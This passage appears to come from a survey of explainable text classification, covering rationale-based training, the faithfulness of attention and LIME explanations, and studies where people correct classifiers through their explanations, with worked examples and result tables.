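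Suppose an annotator has labelled the sentence positive and marked "lavish" as the reason. If the network starts with equal attention on every word, the average gap between its attention and her mark is 0.24. Training can reduce the gap to zero by moving all the attention to "lavish", without changing the output. The highlight then matches her reason, but deleting "lavish" still lowers the probability by only 0.02. The network still relies on "Spielberg" in the lower layer, where the attention highlight doesn't show it.

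Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for this effect in a trained network. They used short passages from film reviews and derived the rationales by a rule from existing annotations of phrases. Their L_rationale measured the gap between the rationales and the attention weights in the network's top layer. After training, they scored the words with that attention and with several methods that the training hadn't targeted. These were attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers; input × gradient; and ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the network.

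The table shows how well each method's scores agreed with the rationales, averaged over 15 training runs. The measure is AUC, which here is the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one.

| Method used to score the words | Ordinary training | Top-layer attention trained on rationales | Attention rollout strictly trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6% | 78.6% | 63.2% |
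| Attention rollout | 27.9% | 27.9% | 89.1% |
| Input × gradient | 50.7% | 50.6% | 67.6% |
| ALTI | 59.0% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| DecompX, with the final classification layer | 58.5% | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| DecompX, without it | 57.5% | 57.8% | 81.3% |

Training the top-layer attention more than doubled its agreement with people but had little or no effect on the scores from other methods. A developer who looked only at attention would have concluded that the network now relied on the words people marked. The researchers checked each layer and found that only the top one had improved. They conclude that the network met the training target in that layer while still using other words in lower layers. The other methods are also imperfect measures of what the network used, but they work in different ways and all showed little or no change.

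For the last column, Ferreira and colleagues required L_rationale to stay below a strict limit and used attention rollout as the target. Since rollout covers every layer, the network had fewer places to use unmarked words, and agreement rose on all six measures. This is good evidence that rationale training can change what a network relies on.

The network with strictly trained rollout relied most on the marked words but did worst on unfamiliar texts. On full film reviews, which differ from the short training passages, its average F1 was 89.6, compared with 91.0 for ordinary training and 93.1 for trained attention. On Yelp reviews, the corresponding figures were 92.4, 94.4 and 95.1. The network with trained attention hardly relied on the marked words more than the ordinarily trained one did, and much of its average gain came from having fewer bad runs. Ferreira and colleagues therefore doubt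 the usual explanation for such gains, that classifiers generalise better when they use the same evidence as people. They tested only sentiment analysis and one kind of network, so the result may not hold everywhere.

### Training the model without training its explanation

Resck and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the explanation out of the loss. Their method trains the classifier on the marked words themselves:

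1. It takes the words an annotator marked and treats them as a text on their own.
2. It picks other sets of words from the same document at random, usually two sets.
3. It computes the classifier's raw score for the correct label on each of these fragments.
4. It penalizes the classifier unless the marked words score well above the random ones.

Let *g*(*r*) be the raw score for the marked words and *g*(*n*₁) and *g*(*n*₂) the scores for the two random sets. For one text, the penalty is

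L_rationale = −ln [ e^*g*(*r*) / (e^*g*(*r*) + e^*g*(*n*₁) + e^*g*(*n*₂)) ]

Resck and colleagues call this a contrastive loss because it compares the marked words with random ones. The loss is near zero when the marked words support the label much more strongly than the random ones do.

The annotator has again labelled the Spielberg sentence positive and marked "lavish", and the random picks are "Spielberg" and "directs". The original classifier scores "lavish" at 0.1, "Spielberg" at 1.9 and "directs" at 0, so the penalty is 2.07. If a revised classifier gives "lavish" a weight of 1.0 and "Spielberg" 0.7, and leaves "dull" at −1.5, the penalty falls to 0.75, but the probability of the correct label also falls.

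| Version | P(positive) | L_label | L_rationale | Total with *w*₂ = 0.05 | Total with *w*₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.47 | 2.07 | 0.55 | 1.27 |
| Revised | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The two weights add up to 1 in both totals. With a *w*₂ of 0.05, the original classifier would have the better total, and with 0.5 the revised one would. In the revised version, deleting "lavish" lowers the probability by 0.24 instead of 0.02. A highlight on "lavish" is now both plausible and faithful, because the classifier itself has changed.

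Real classifiers changed less. Resck and colleagues tested two small neural language models, DistilBERT and BERT-Mini, and a logistic regression based on word frequencies. For each combination of classifier and dataset, they used an optimisation program to try a range of weights, which produced 30 versions in the main experiment. They explained each version with LIME and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the explanations agreed with human marks. They chose one version that seemed a good compromise and compared it with the classifier trained on labels alone.

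| Texts | Classifier | Accuracy (points) | Agreement with marks (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| Hate speech | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Hate speech | Logistic regression | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
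| Film reviews | Logistic regression | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Tweets | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | Logistic regression | +0.24 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Resck and colleagues reverse the scale for sufficiency, so a plus sign means an improvement in every column. Agreement with the marks rose in all nine cases, but by less than 1.2 points in six of them. The largest gain came with a drop of more than nine points in accuracy. The researchers chose the versions by eye from plots of results on the test data, which probably makes the trade-off look somewhat better than it would on new texts.

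Many of DistilBERT's explanations of hate speech already matched the marks perfectly and couldn't improve. Excluding them raises the average gain in agreement from 1.1 points to 3.3, so the method helped most where the original explanations were poor.

### The dispute over teaching plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility because an explanation can convince people without being faithful. Their objection applies well to the first network in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments. Its attention highlights came to look like human reasons, but its decisions still depended on much the same words as before.

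Resck and colleagues answer that they never adjust the explanation to convince anyone. Their loss contains no explanation method, so the classifier can't learn to manipulate one. Training changes the classifier's reasoning, and they then use LIME to explain the result. They add, following Zhou and colleagues, that if two explanations are equally correct, people may more easily understand the one closer to human reasons.

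This reply works only if the model's reasoning really changes. For the neural language models, Resck and colleagues trained only the final layer, in some cases after training the whole network in the ordinary way. They acknowledge that removing a network's shortcuts would require changing most, if not all, of its weights. A new final layer can give more importance to some of the features the earlier layers compute, but it can't change how those layers compute them.

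The faithfulness scores are mixed. Sufficiency rose substantially in several cases, and Resck and colleagues point out that any losses in comprehensiveness were usually much smaller. But the sufficiency test gives the classifier only the highlighted words, and the contrastive loss trains it on similar short fragments. This training could make the classifier more confident about fragments without making it rely more on the same words when it reads a whole text. The comprehensiveness test uses nearly complete texts, and scores on it fell in six of the nine cases. These results don't show that the explanations became less faithful overall, but they only weakly support the claim that the classifiers came to depend more on the highlighted words.

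A comparison with an older method supports the same conclusion. The hate speech dataset's developers had trained a version of BERT, a widely used language model, by adding a loss on its last layer of attention. Resck and colleagues used LIME to explain both this model and their own. Their model agreed slightly better with the marks (73.0 against 72.0) and had slightly better sufficiency (0.14 against 0.12). The older model was more accurate (67.5% against 66.5%) and had clearly better comprehensiveness (0.53 against 0.40). Training attention directly is open to the objection about hidden reasons, but the older model scored better on comprehensiveness even when explained by LIME, a separate method.

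Both of Strout and colleagues' networks got some of the same reviews wrong. Even a perfectly faithful highlight, which marks exactly the words that led to a wrong label, can still persuade a reader to accept that label. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to show people wrong labels with both kinds of highlight and count how many they catch. Resck and colleagues ran no study with new participants because they considered it redundant when annotators had already marked the texts. That is reasonable for plausibility, but the marks can't show whether a reader would notice a mistake or predict the classifier's next decision.

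### More marks or more documents

Marking passages takes time that annotators could spend labelling more documents. Metzner and colleagues compared the two approaches on an unusually large scale, with 99,125 rationales for where in the body a cancer began. The classifier had to choose among 69 sites.

The marks came from a working system in which a program assigns codes to pathology reports and specialists check about a tenth of the reports it codes successfully. If a specialist disagrees with the program's first choice of diagnosis, she enters the right one and marks the words that support it. This is closer to human-in-the-loop design than most rationale collection because people respond to a model's output, but Metzner and colleagues trained new classifiers. The average rationale had about 14 words and covered 4% of its report.

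They trained two neural classifiers, a standard language model for long clinical texts and one that added attention to individual words and phrases. The table gives accuracy and macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the cancer sites and so counts rare sites as much as common ones.

| Training data | Standard model, accuracy | Standard model, macro F1 | Model with added attention, accuracy | Model with added attention, macro F1 |
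|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| The same reports and 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| The same reports and 96,679 further reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Extra reports helped more than extra rationales on every measure. For the standard model, the rationales made no significant difference, while the reports raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Metzner and colleagues advise developers to label more documents if they want accuracy.

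The comparison counts documents and rationales, but not the hours people spent on them. Someone who has already read a report to correct its label can mark a few words quickly, and the researchers agree that collecting both at once gives the most benefit for the effort. Some of the benefit of the extra reports may also be due to their similarity to the test reports, if both came from the same general pool. Most of the test reports came from a random sample of the registries' reports, while the first 87,252 reports were ones that specialists had corrected.

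Metzner and colleagues measured explainability on 2,446 test reports that had rationales. They took the words to which the second model gave the most attention and counted how many a specialist had marked. Training on reports and rationales together produced the highest overlap. Adding more reports instead of rationales produced a similar overlap for attention to words but a lower one for attention to phrases. Models trained in the different ways shared up to 60% of the marked words they highlighted. The researchers describe explainability with rationales as "only slightly better" than with extra reports. Both of the earlier doubts apply to this result because it measures attention and plausibility.

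Another of their experiments suggests that the marked words added little to the classifiers' accuracy. Metzner and colleagues deleted the marked passages from the training reports, trained both models on what was left and tested them on full reports. The standard model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 88.1%, and the other model's stayed at 90.0%. When trained on only the marked passages, the models reached 80.1% and 78.0%. A pathology report probably contains several clues to the site of a cancer, and a specialist needs to mark only one or two. She can therefore give a good reason for the diagnosis even if the classifier can reach it from other clues. The rationales also had low comprehensiveness.

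### Choosing which marks to use

If some rationales are more useful than others, a developer might train only on the best. Metzner and colleagues filtered rationales by sufficiency, which is whether the passage alone is enough to reproduce the model's prediction. Dropping the worst 2,500 or so raised the standard model's macro F1 from 0.571 to 0.586. A stricter filter raised it to 0.580 but lowered the score of the model with added attention from 0.617 to 0.610.

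In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) investigated why sufficiency is such a poor guide. They trained four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets, covering tasks such as detecting arguments, sentiment and hate speech. They compared ordinary training with training that added a second loss on the last layer of attention, and repeated every run three times.

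The second loss raised the average F1 in 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. Based on the percentages Kamp and colleagues report, only 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task improved consistently across the runs (5 for BERT, 3 for Pythia, 2 for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo). The clearest success was BERT's detection of arguments on topics missing from its training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

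Sufficiency did not predict where the marks would help. Kamp and colleagues found no significant relationship across whole datasets. For individual texts, the models often classified more accurately when the unmarked words added the most to their confidence, although Kamp and colleagues had expected them to do best when the marked words were enough by themselves. They conclude that sufficiency measures the influence of the surrounding words more than the value of the marked ones.

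Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. For the correct label's probability to drop by 0.6 between the full text and the marked words alone, it must be at least 0.6 on the full text, so the model must have classified the full text correctly. Large drops therefore accompany correct predictions, whichever words are marked. This makes the reversed pattern less surprising, but it doesn't make sufficiency a better way to choose rationales.

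They also compared keeping every word that any annotator of hate speech had marked with keeping only the words that all of them had marked. Models mostly learned more from the larger set. A word that only one person marks may still be useful evidence, so a system that gives more influence to reliable annotators, as MARTA does, has to distinguish careless marks from legitimate disagreement.

### Deciding from the marked words alone

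A more drastic remedy for hidden reasons is to let the classifier see only the words that serve as reasons. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl, 2026) describes such a system, which sorts posts about natural disasters into classes such as infrastructure damage and rescue effort. Three annotators marked the words in each post that explained its class, and they agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (a version of kappa for more than two annotators).

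The system works in two stages:

1. One network reads the whole post, including its picture, and learns from the human marks which words are reasons. It also learns to predict the class.
2. A program matches the chosen words with parts of the picture, so nobody has to mark the pictures by hand.
3. The program replaces all the other words with asterisks and blurs the rest of the picture.
4. The second stage predicts the class from what remains.

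In the researchers' example, asterisks replace all of a long message about a storm except "Tree uprooted and whole wall collapsed". The second stage cannot use the name of the town or the hashtag, because it receives neither. This is a stronger guarantee than a highlight from LIME or attention can give. The design also need not reduce accuracy. In the comparisons that Nguyen and colleagues report, the system's macro F1 was between 2% and 35% higher than that of existing methods. Its performance dropped by 51% without the chosen words and picture parts, but a large drop is expected because the second stage receives little else.

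The system that Nguyen and colleagues call interpretable by design is only partly interpretable in the sense used here. A person can read the input to the second stage, but can't follow how its neural network gets from "whole wall collapsed" to "infrastructure damage". The first stage is also a network she can't interpret, and it receives the whole post. If it selected no words from posts it classified as irrelevant, the second stage could learn that a row of asterisks means "not humanitarian". The first stage would then effectively decide the label for those posts, with access to the hashtag and the name of the town.

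## Correcting a classifier through its explanations

Annotators who mark rationales usually finish before anyone knows what the classifier will do with them. Explanatory debugging starts from the classifier's own reasons and asks people to correct those. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, proposed the approach for programs that learn from individual users, such as desktop organisers. The cycle has four steps:

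1. The program classifies a text and shows the reasons for its decision.
2. A person corrects the reasons, for example by striking out a word that shouldn't count.
3. The program updates the classifier.
4. The program shows the new decisions and reasons, and the person decides whether to continue.

A person practically has to read an explanation to correct it, and then sees what the correction did. This form of human involvement should therefore be the most likely to teach people how a classifier works.

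### One correction to the Spielberg classifier

The invented film-review classifier has weights of +1.9 for "Spielberg", −1.5 for "dull" and +0.1 for "lavish", so it labels "Spielberg directs a dull but lavish film" positive. A highlight shows the director's name as the main reason. A user objects that a name isn't praise and sets its weight to 0. The sum falls from 0.5 to −1.4 and P(positive) from 0.62 to 0.20, so the classifier now labels the sentence negative.

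Deleting the name from the sentence also gave 0.20 in the comprehensiveness test. But deletion did not change the classifier, while the new weight affects every other review that names Spielberg.

| Review | P(positive) before | P(positive) after |
|---|---|---|
| Spielberg directs a dull but lavish film | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Even Spielberg can be dull | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| A lavish Spielberg epic | 0.88 | 0.52 |
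| Spielberg's best film in years | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| A dull film | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The edit also corrects the second review, which the user never saw. But it leaves the classifier undecided about "Spielberg's best film in years", because "best" has no weight and the name was the only word the classifier had relied on. The user saw only one sentence and one highlight when she made the change, so she could easily have missed this. A good interface would list the reviews whose probabilities changed.

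She could have had the program retrain without the name instead of fixing one weight by hand. The algorithm would then adjust the other weights, and might give "best" the weight it lacked. It might also put weight on a substitute for the name, such as the title of one of his films.

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews fifteen studies of such corrections, thirteen of which included text classification. It distinguishes three ways to update a model: changing its parameters directly, changing its training data, and influencing the training process. At the time of the survey, no study had tested which technique suits which task or type of model.

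### Editing the weights directly

Direct editing needs a classifier whose parameters a person can read. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, used multinomial naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders. To score a folder, the classifier multiplies the folder's share of the training messages by the probability of each word in the new message. It estimates those probabilities as

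P(word | folder) = (*F* + *p*) / (Σ*F* + Σ*p*)

*F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and *p* is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, added to prevent a probability of zero. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. EluciDebug shows each word as a pair of bars, one per folder, and lets the user change *p* by dragging a bar up or down.

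Suppose the totals for hockey and baseball are both 100, and "canadian" occurs twice in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones. With one imaginary occurrence added for each topic, the word's probabilities are 3/100 and 1/100. If the folders are the same size, a message whose only known word is "canadian" has a 0.75 probability of being about hockey. A user who thinks the word should count more toward hockey raises its imaginary hockey occurrences from 1 to 7. The word's hockey probability becomes 9/106, or 0.085, and the message's probability of being about hockey rises to 0.89.

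The formula also affects words the user never adjusted. The hockey total is now 106, so every other word becomes slightly less probable in that folder. If "player" had a probability of 0.10 in both folders, it drops to 0.094 for hockey and becomes weak evidence for baseball.

Kulesza and colleagues wanted explanations to be truthful and complete without overwhelming people. A list of thousands of words would have been too much, so they started the classifier with only ten, after tests showed that using up to fifty didn't improve it. The program shows all of these words, the sizes of the folders and the confidence of each prediction. Arrows mark what has changed since the last edit, and an undo button reverses that edit.

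This classifier was interpretable by design before anyone corrected it. On average, participants removed 7.4 of the ten original words and added 34.5 new ones, which left about 36. The corrected classifier was longer, but people had chosen most of its words and could presumably explain why they were there.

### A direct test of understanding

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug. The other 37, the control group, used a version without explanations or word editing, so they could only label messages. Everyone had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that separated hockey messages from baseball messages. The classifier began with five labelled messages on each sport, and participants had 1,185 unlabelled ones to work with.

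The researchers then tested participants' mental models with a new pair of topics, swimming and tennis. Participants read three short messages and learned that the software had trained only on these. They then said how it would classify twelve more, and why. The researchers had written each of these twelve so that a single factor determined its classification: an obvious word, a subtle word that happened to occur in the training messages, or the relative size of the folders.

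Because people could guess the topic, the researchers ignored the predictions and scored only the reasons. A correct reason earned two points and a partly correct one earned one, for a maximum of 24. The person who marked the answers didn't know which group each participant was in.

| What decided the message | Maximum | Control group | EluciDebug group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
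| Subtle words | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Folder sizes | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The EluciDebug group's total was 52% higher (p < .001). This is much better evidence than people's ratings of their own understanding, because participants had to explain particular decisions, and the new topics meant that they couldn't just repeat what they remembered about hockey.

But the study doesn't show that making corrections caused the gain. The EluciDebug group had both explanations and the means to correct them, while the control group had neither. A third group that saw the explanations but could only label messages would have separated their effects. During the test, only the EluciDebug group had a chart of the swimming and tennis classifier's important words. About three quarters of the gain came from subtle words, which participants could look up on the chart. The result may partly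 reflect people's ability to read a chart they have practised with, which is useful but doesn't require much memory or insight into the classifier.

The scores for folder size support this suspicion. EluciDebug displayed the sizes in a bar graph for each prediction, but most participants in both groups didn't answer a single question about them correctly. The difference between the groups was not significant either (p = .099).

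Which group had the more accurate classifiers depended on the words the classifiers could use. The EluciDebug group's classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.85, against 0.77 for control classifiers limited to ten words. When the researchers retrained both groups' classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the control group's scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. Control participants had labelled an average of 182 messages each, compared with 47 in the EluciDebug group. Participants with better mental models tended to have more accurate classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

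### From naive Bayes to neural networks

In naive Bayes, the bars on the screen represent the model's parameters directly, so an explanation can be complete and a correction does what the user asked. Kulesza and colleagues left open whether the approach would suit other kinds of model.

A neural network has no single weight for "canadian", so any score for the word has to come from a post hoc method. That score may be wrong, and it generally describes one text at a time. Dragging a bar can't change the network directly because no parameter corresponds to the bar. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also note that it is hard to follow the principles of truthful and complete explanation with complex models.

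The 52% gain therefore supports only the claim that people who can inspect and adjust every word in a small word-count classifier can learn which evidence it uses. Hase and Bansal's experiment is closer to what a user of a neural network would face, and in it LIME highlights didn't measurably help people predict how the model would classify film reviews.

Some designs restore people's access to readable parameters, such as the editable factors in *IDEA*, but the language model's own weights remain as hard to read as before.

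### Removing misleading words from the training data

Changing the training data works with any classifier, including one whose parameters nobody can interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with a support vector machine that used names and message headers to classify religious newsgroup posts. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning read ten-word LIME explanations of ten posts and marked the words they thought the classifier should ignore. The program deleted these words from the training data and retrained the classifier.

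In the first round, ten workers each produced a different classifier. Five new workers then corrected each of those, and another five corrected each of the results, producing 250 final classifiers. A program chose posts whose explanations together covered as many of the important words as possible. Over the three rounds, workers deleted about 200 words for a typical final classifier, compared with 157 when the program chose posts at random.

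The researchers tested the classifiers on religious web pages that the workers never saw. The original classifier was right on only 57.3% of these, and average accuracy rose considerably over the three rounds. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, or about eleven minutes for all three. Choosing the posts for coverage gave better results than choosing them at random.

The retrained classifier was more accurate on new texts but no easier to read than the original. The researchers didn't ask the workers how the classifier would label another page, and the workers could do the task well without knowing. To strike out "Posting", a worker only has to see that the word has nothing to do with religion.

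In a separate experiment with photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people diagnose a fault. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and afterwards 25 did. None of them corrected the classifier, so reading the explanations was enough to notice the fault, at least when it was so conspicuous.

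### Adding counterexamples

Deleting a word from all the training data is crude, since it might be useful in some texts. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe a method called CAIPI that adds examples instead. It builds on active learning:

1. The program selects an unlabelled text, usually one the classifier is unsure about.
2. It shows the predicted label and a LIME explanation.
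3. If the label is wrong, the user supplies the right one.
4. If the label is right but the explanation includes irrelevant words, the user marks them.
5. For each marked word, the program makes several copies of the text in which that word is different and everything else, including the label, stays the same.
6. It adds the text and the copies to the training data and retrains the classifier.

Under these rules, the user could not object to "Spielberg" in the original sentence. The predicted label was wrong, so the program would only ask her for the correct one. That label would not identify which word caused the error, so a simple form of training that adjusts weights after each example would lower the weights of all seven words in the sentence equally, including "lavish".

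A classifier correctly labels "Spielberg directs a lavish film" as positive but relies mostly on the name. A user marks "Spielberg", and the program adds "Campion directs a lavish film" and "Kurosawa directs a lavish film", both labelled positive. "Lavish" can explain the label in all three sentences, whereas "Spielberg" appears in only one.

Teso and Kersting explain why this should work for a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If two copies lie at exactly that minimum distance on the same side, they have equal scores. The sentences differ only in the name, so

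*w*(Spielberg) + *w*(the other words) = *w*(Campion) + *w*(the other words)

and the two names must have the same weight. That weight need not be zero. If "Campion" also appears mainly in favourable reviews, both names could still count as praise. Copies that lie further from the boundary don't impose even this condition. Counterexamples therefore give the algorithm a reason to stop using a word, whereas setting a weight to zero guarantees it.

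The effect also depends on the learning algorithm. In a test with small coloured images, two rules each fitted all the labels, and the corrections were meant to steer the classifier towards one of them. The corrections had little effect on a support vector machine that could spread its weight over many features, but worked much better on a version whose training favoured a few large weights. The researchers conclude that the model must be able to represent the intended rule clearly.

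For text, Teso and Kersting used the same religious newsgroups with a logistic regression and a variant of the counterexamples. No person took part. An algorithm chose about a fifth of the words as relevant, and a simulated user corrected every departure from that list without error. These corrections consistently brought the words in LIME's explanations closer to the list. The experiment shows that the update can work when the corrections are perfect, but it did not test human understanding.

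Their study with people used 17 students and toy images. The students watched three training sessions with identical predictions. Without explanations, 35% believed that the program had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and fell to 12% when they didn't. The explanations changed the students' beliefs in the right direction, but the students made no corrections, so the study can't show whether correcting adds anything.

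*LIMEADE* (2020) applies a similar idea to models with features that people can't read. It turns a user's advice about the words in an explanation into artificial examples and retrains the original model on them. As with CAIPI, users can influence the model, but retraining doesn't make it more readable.

### Switching off learned features

People can review the features that a neural network has learned instead of correcting single decisions. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) took this approach with convolutional networks, which detect short patterns of neighbouring words. Each network had 30 learned features. *FIND* displayed each feature as a word cloud of the phrases that activated it in the training texts, with the strongest in the largest type. One cloud for a sentiment classifier contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

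Crowd workers said which class, if any, each cloud was relevant to. If the majority disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers switched it off. The network calculates its class probabilities as

**p** = softmax((**W** ⊙ **Q**)**f** + **b**)

Here **f** lists the feature values, **W** holds the weight of each feature for each class, and **b** holds a constant for each class. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. **Q** is a grid of ones that multiplies the weights entry by entry, so changing a feature's column to zeros removes that feature's influence on every text. The researchers then retrained the last layer's remaining weights and left the earlier layers unchanged.

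They tested the method on networks with known faults. One network used gender as a clue when classifying short biographies as a surgeon's or a nurse's. Another used people's names to classify the religious newsgroup posts. The table shows averages over three networks per task.

| Task and measure | Features switched off | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse: gender difference in false positives | 11.3 of 30 | 0.250 | 0.163 |
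| Surgeon or nurse: gender difference in false negatives | 11.3 of 30 | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Christianity or atheism: F1 on newsgroup posts | 14.3 of 30 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Christianity or atheism: F1 on web pages | 14.3 of 30 | 0.731 | 0.799 |

The networks became less biased on the first task. On the second, they did slightly worse on the kind of text they were trained on and better on other kinds, as one would expect if workers removed clues specific to the newsgroup. Sentiment classifiers trained on clothing reviews also improved on other kinds of review, but less clearly, since most of their features were already relevant.

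The workers' judgments did not always help. One classifier of abusive language tended to treat texts about women as abusive, and switching off the features the workers rejected increased this gender bias. Many of the remaining features detected phrases both abusive and about women. One annotator then switched off every feature whose word cloud contained gendered words, 18 of 30 on average. This reduced the bias on three of four measures but lowered F1 by 4% on one dataset and 1% on the other.

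Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also ran an experiment that they interpret as a test of understanding. Workers rated the word clouds, and the researchers ranked the features by how well the ratings matched the network's use of them. Switching off the ten highest-ranked features hurt performance more than switching off the ten lowest, so people could tell useful features from poor ones. But none of the experiments asked workers to predict the network's output, and someone can recognise that "love my" expresses approval without knowing how the network will combine it with 29 other features in a new review.

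A network corrected in this way is a little easier to inspect. On the newsgroup task, about 16 features remained active instead of 30, and a person who trusts the word clouds can see how much each feature counts towards each class. The features are no more readable, however, and a single feature may respond to several unrelated patterns. Like the unnamed concepts in a bottleneck model, they have example phrases instead of names.

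The effort also grows with the network. With ten workers per feature, a network with 30 features needs 300 answers. BERT has 768 features before its last layer and would need 7,680. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest reviewing larger components of such models.

Only two of the fifteen studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey used pretrained language models like BERT. In one, by Yao and colleagues, people used structured statements to describe their reasoning about a mistake. One statement, about hate speech, was an instruction to give more importance to "dumb" and a hateful word when "dumb" came directly before the hateful word. This lets people correct how the model handles a combination of words, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that it also requires more expertise.

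### When a reasonable correction hurts other decisions

Even when an explanation is completely faithful, a correction that fixes one text can make the classifier worse on others. The Spielberg classifier gives "There isn't a dull moment in this lavish film" a 0.20 probability of being positive because it cannot connect "isn't" with "dull". The highlight correctly shows "dull" as the reason for the negative label. If the user sets the weight of "dull" to 0, the probability rises to 0.52 and the label becomes correct. But "A dull film" now gets 0.50, and "Spielberg directs a dull but lavish film" rises from 0.62 to 0.88 when the name keeps its original weight. The original error comes from how the classifier handles negation, which changing a single word's weight cannot fix.

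*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) tested whether such narrow decisions damage classifiers. The researchers asked 25 people with machine-learning experience to improve a film-review classifier by judging 56 words, one at a time. For each word, participants saw ten short extracts and the classifier's F1 with and without the word on a development set of 100 reviews. If they rejected the word, the program retrained the classifier without it. The researchers then tested the final classifier on 2,500 other reviews.

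On average, participants raised F1 on the development set, which they could see, from 0.767 to 0.807, but F1 on the other reviews fell from 0.774 to 0.763. Scores rose and fell along the way, even for participants who ended with a better classifier. The development set has only 100 reviews, so a word can easily look useful or harmful by chance, and each participant had 56 opportunities to be misled this way. But participants were influenced about three times as strongly by how positive or negative a word sounded as by the change in F1.

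Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite this study for the risk that local improvements make overall performance worse, but its evidence of actual harm is weaker than that suggests. The drop of 1.1 points was not statistically significant (p = .230), and some participants' classifiers improved. Wu and colleagues also ran 97,200 simulations with three datasets and several learning algorithms. In one set, a simulated user changed words until the classifier labeled a misclassified document correctly, then kept the changes if the development score improved. They had expected this strategy to do worst, but it had no significant net effect. Overall, the interactive edits did not reliably improve or worsen performance.

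This seems to conflict with the newsgroup experiments, where crowd workers with less expertise produced clear gains. The choice of test texts probably explains much of the difference. Ribeiro and colleagues tested on web pages from another source, where the newsgroup's names and headers were useless, so removing them could only help. In the film experiment, the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so a word that predicted the label in training would usually predict it in the test as well.

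The effect of edits also depends on the amount of training data. In the simulations, edits tended to help slightly with 500 examples and were more likely to do harm with larger numbers. EluciDebug's users started with only ten labelled messages, so their knowledge of sport had much more to add.

### When the explanation points to the wrong fault

People can only correct the reasons they see. The invented two-layer network described earlier put all its attention on "lavish" but based its decision on "Spielberg". A user who saw "lavish" highlighted next to a positive label would see no mistake, and CAIPI's rules would require nothing from her. If she objected to "lavish" and the program shifted the attention to another word, the network's output would stay the same.

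LIME can cause similar problems because it works from random samples. Teso and Kersting note that it sometimes gives different explanations for the same prediction. They ran it ten times for each text and kept the words it selected most often. Without this precaution, a user might strike out a word that appeared by chance, or think her correction had worked because the word happened to be missing from the next explanation.

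FIND provides some evidence that the quality of the explanation affects the repair. When Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repeated their rating experiment with a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, the results were less promising. They suspect that the word clouds didn't accurately show what this network's features responded to. For convolutional networks, the program could take the phrases directly from the step that selects them.

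Users can also take a faithful explanation for a mistaken one. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of "problems", which predicts a positive label in product reviews, probably because satisfied customers often write that they had none. A user who removes the word removes real evidence. FIND's workers faced a less clear-cut case with "my … year old", a pattern common in favourable reviews of children's clothes. Disabling features like this helped on reviews of music and restaurants, but a shop that sells only clothes might have done better to keep them.

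## What giving feedback does to understanding and trust

People who correct a classifier also read its explanations, see some of its mistakes and form opinions about them. This could teach them something even if the developer never uses their corrections. To test this, researchers have to keep the model the same for everyone. They tell some participants that their feedback will improve the classifier, leave it unchanged, and compare these participants with others who gave less feedback or none.

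### Trust, perceived accuracy and understanding

In experiments of this kind, researchers usually ask participants how much they trust the classifier and how accurate they think it is. Some also ask participants how well they feel they understand it, but few test that understanding.

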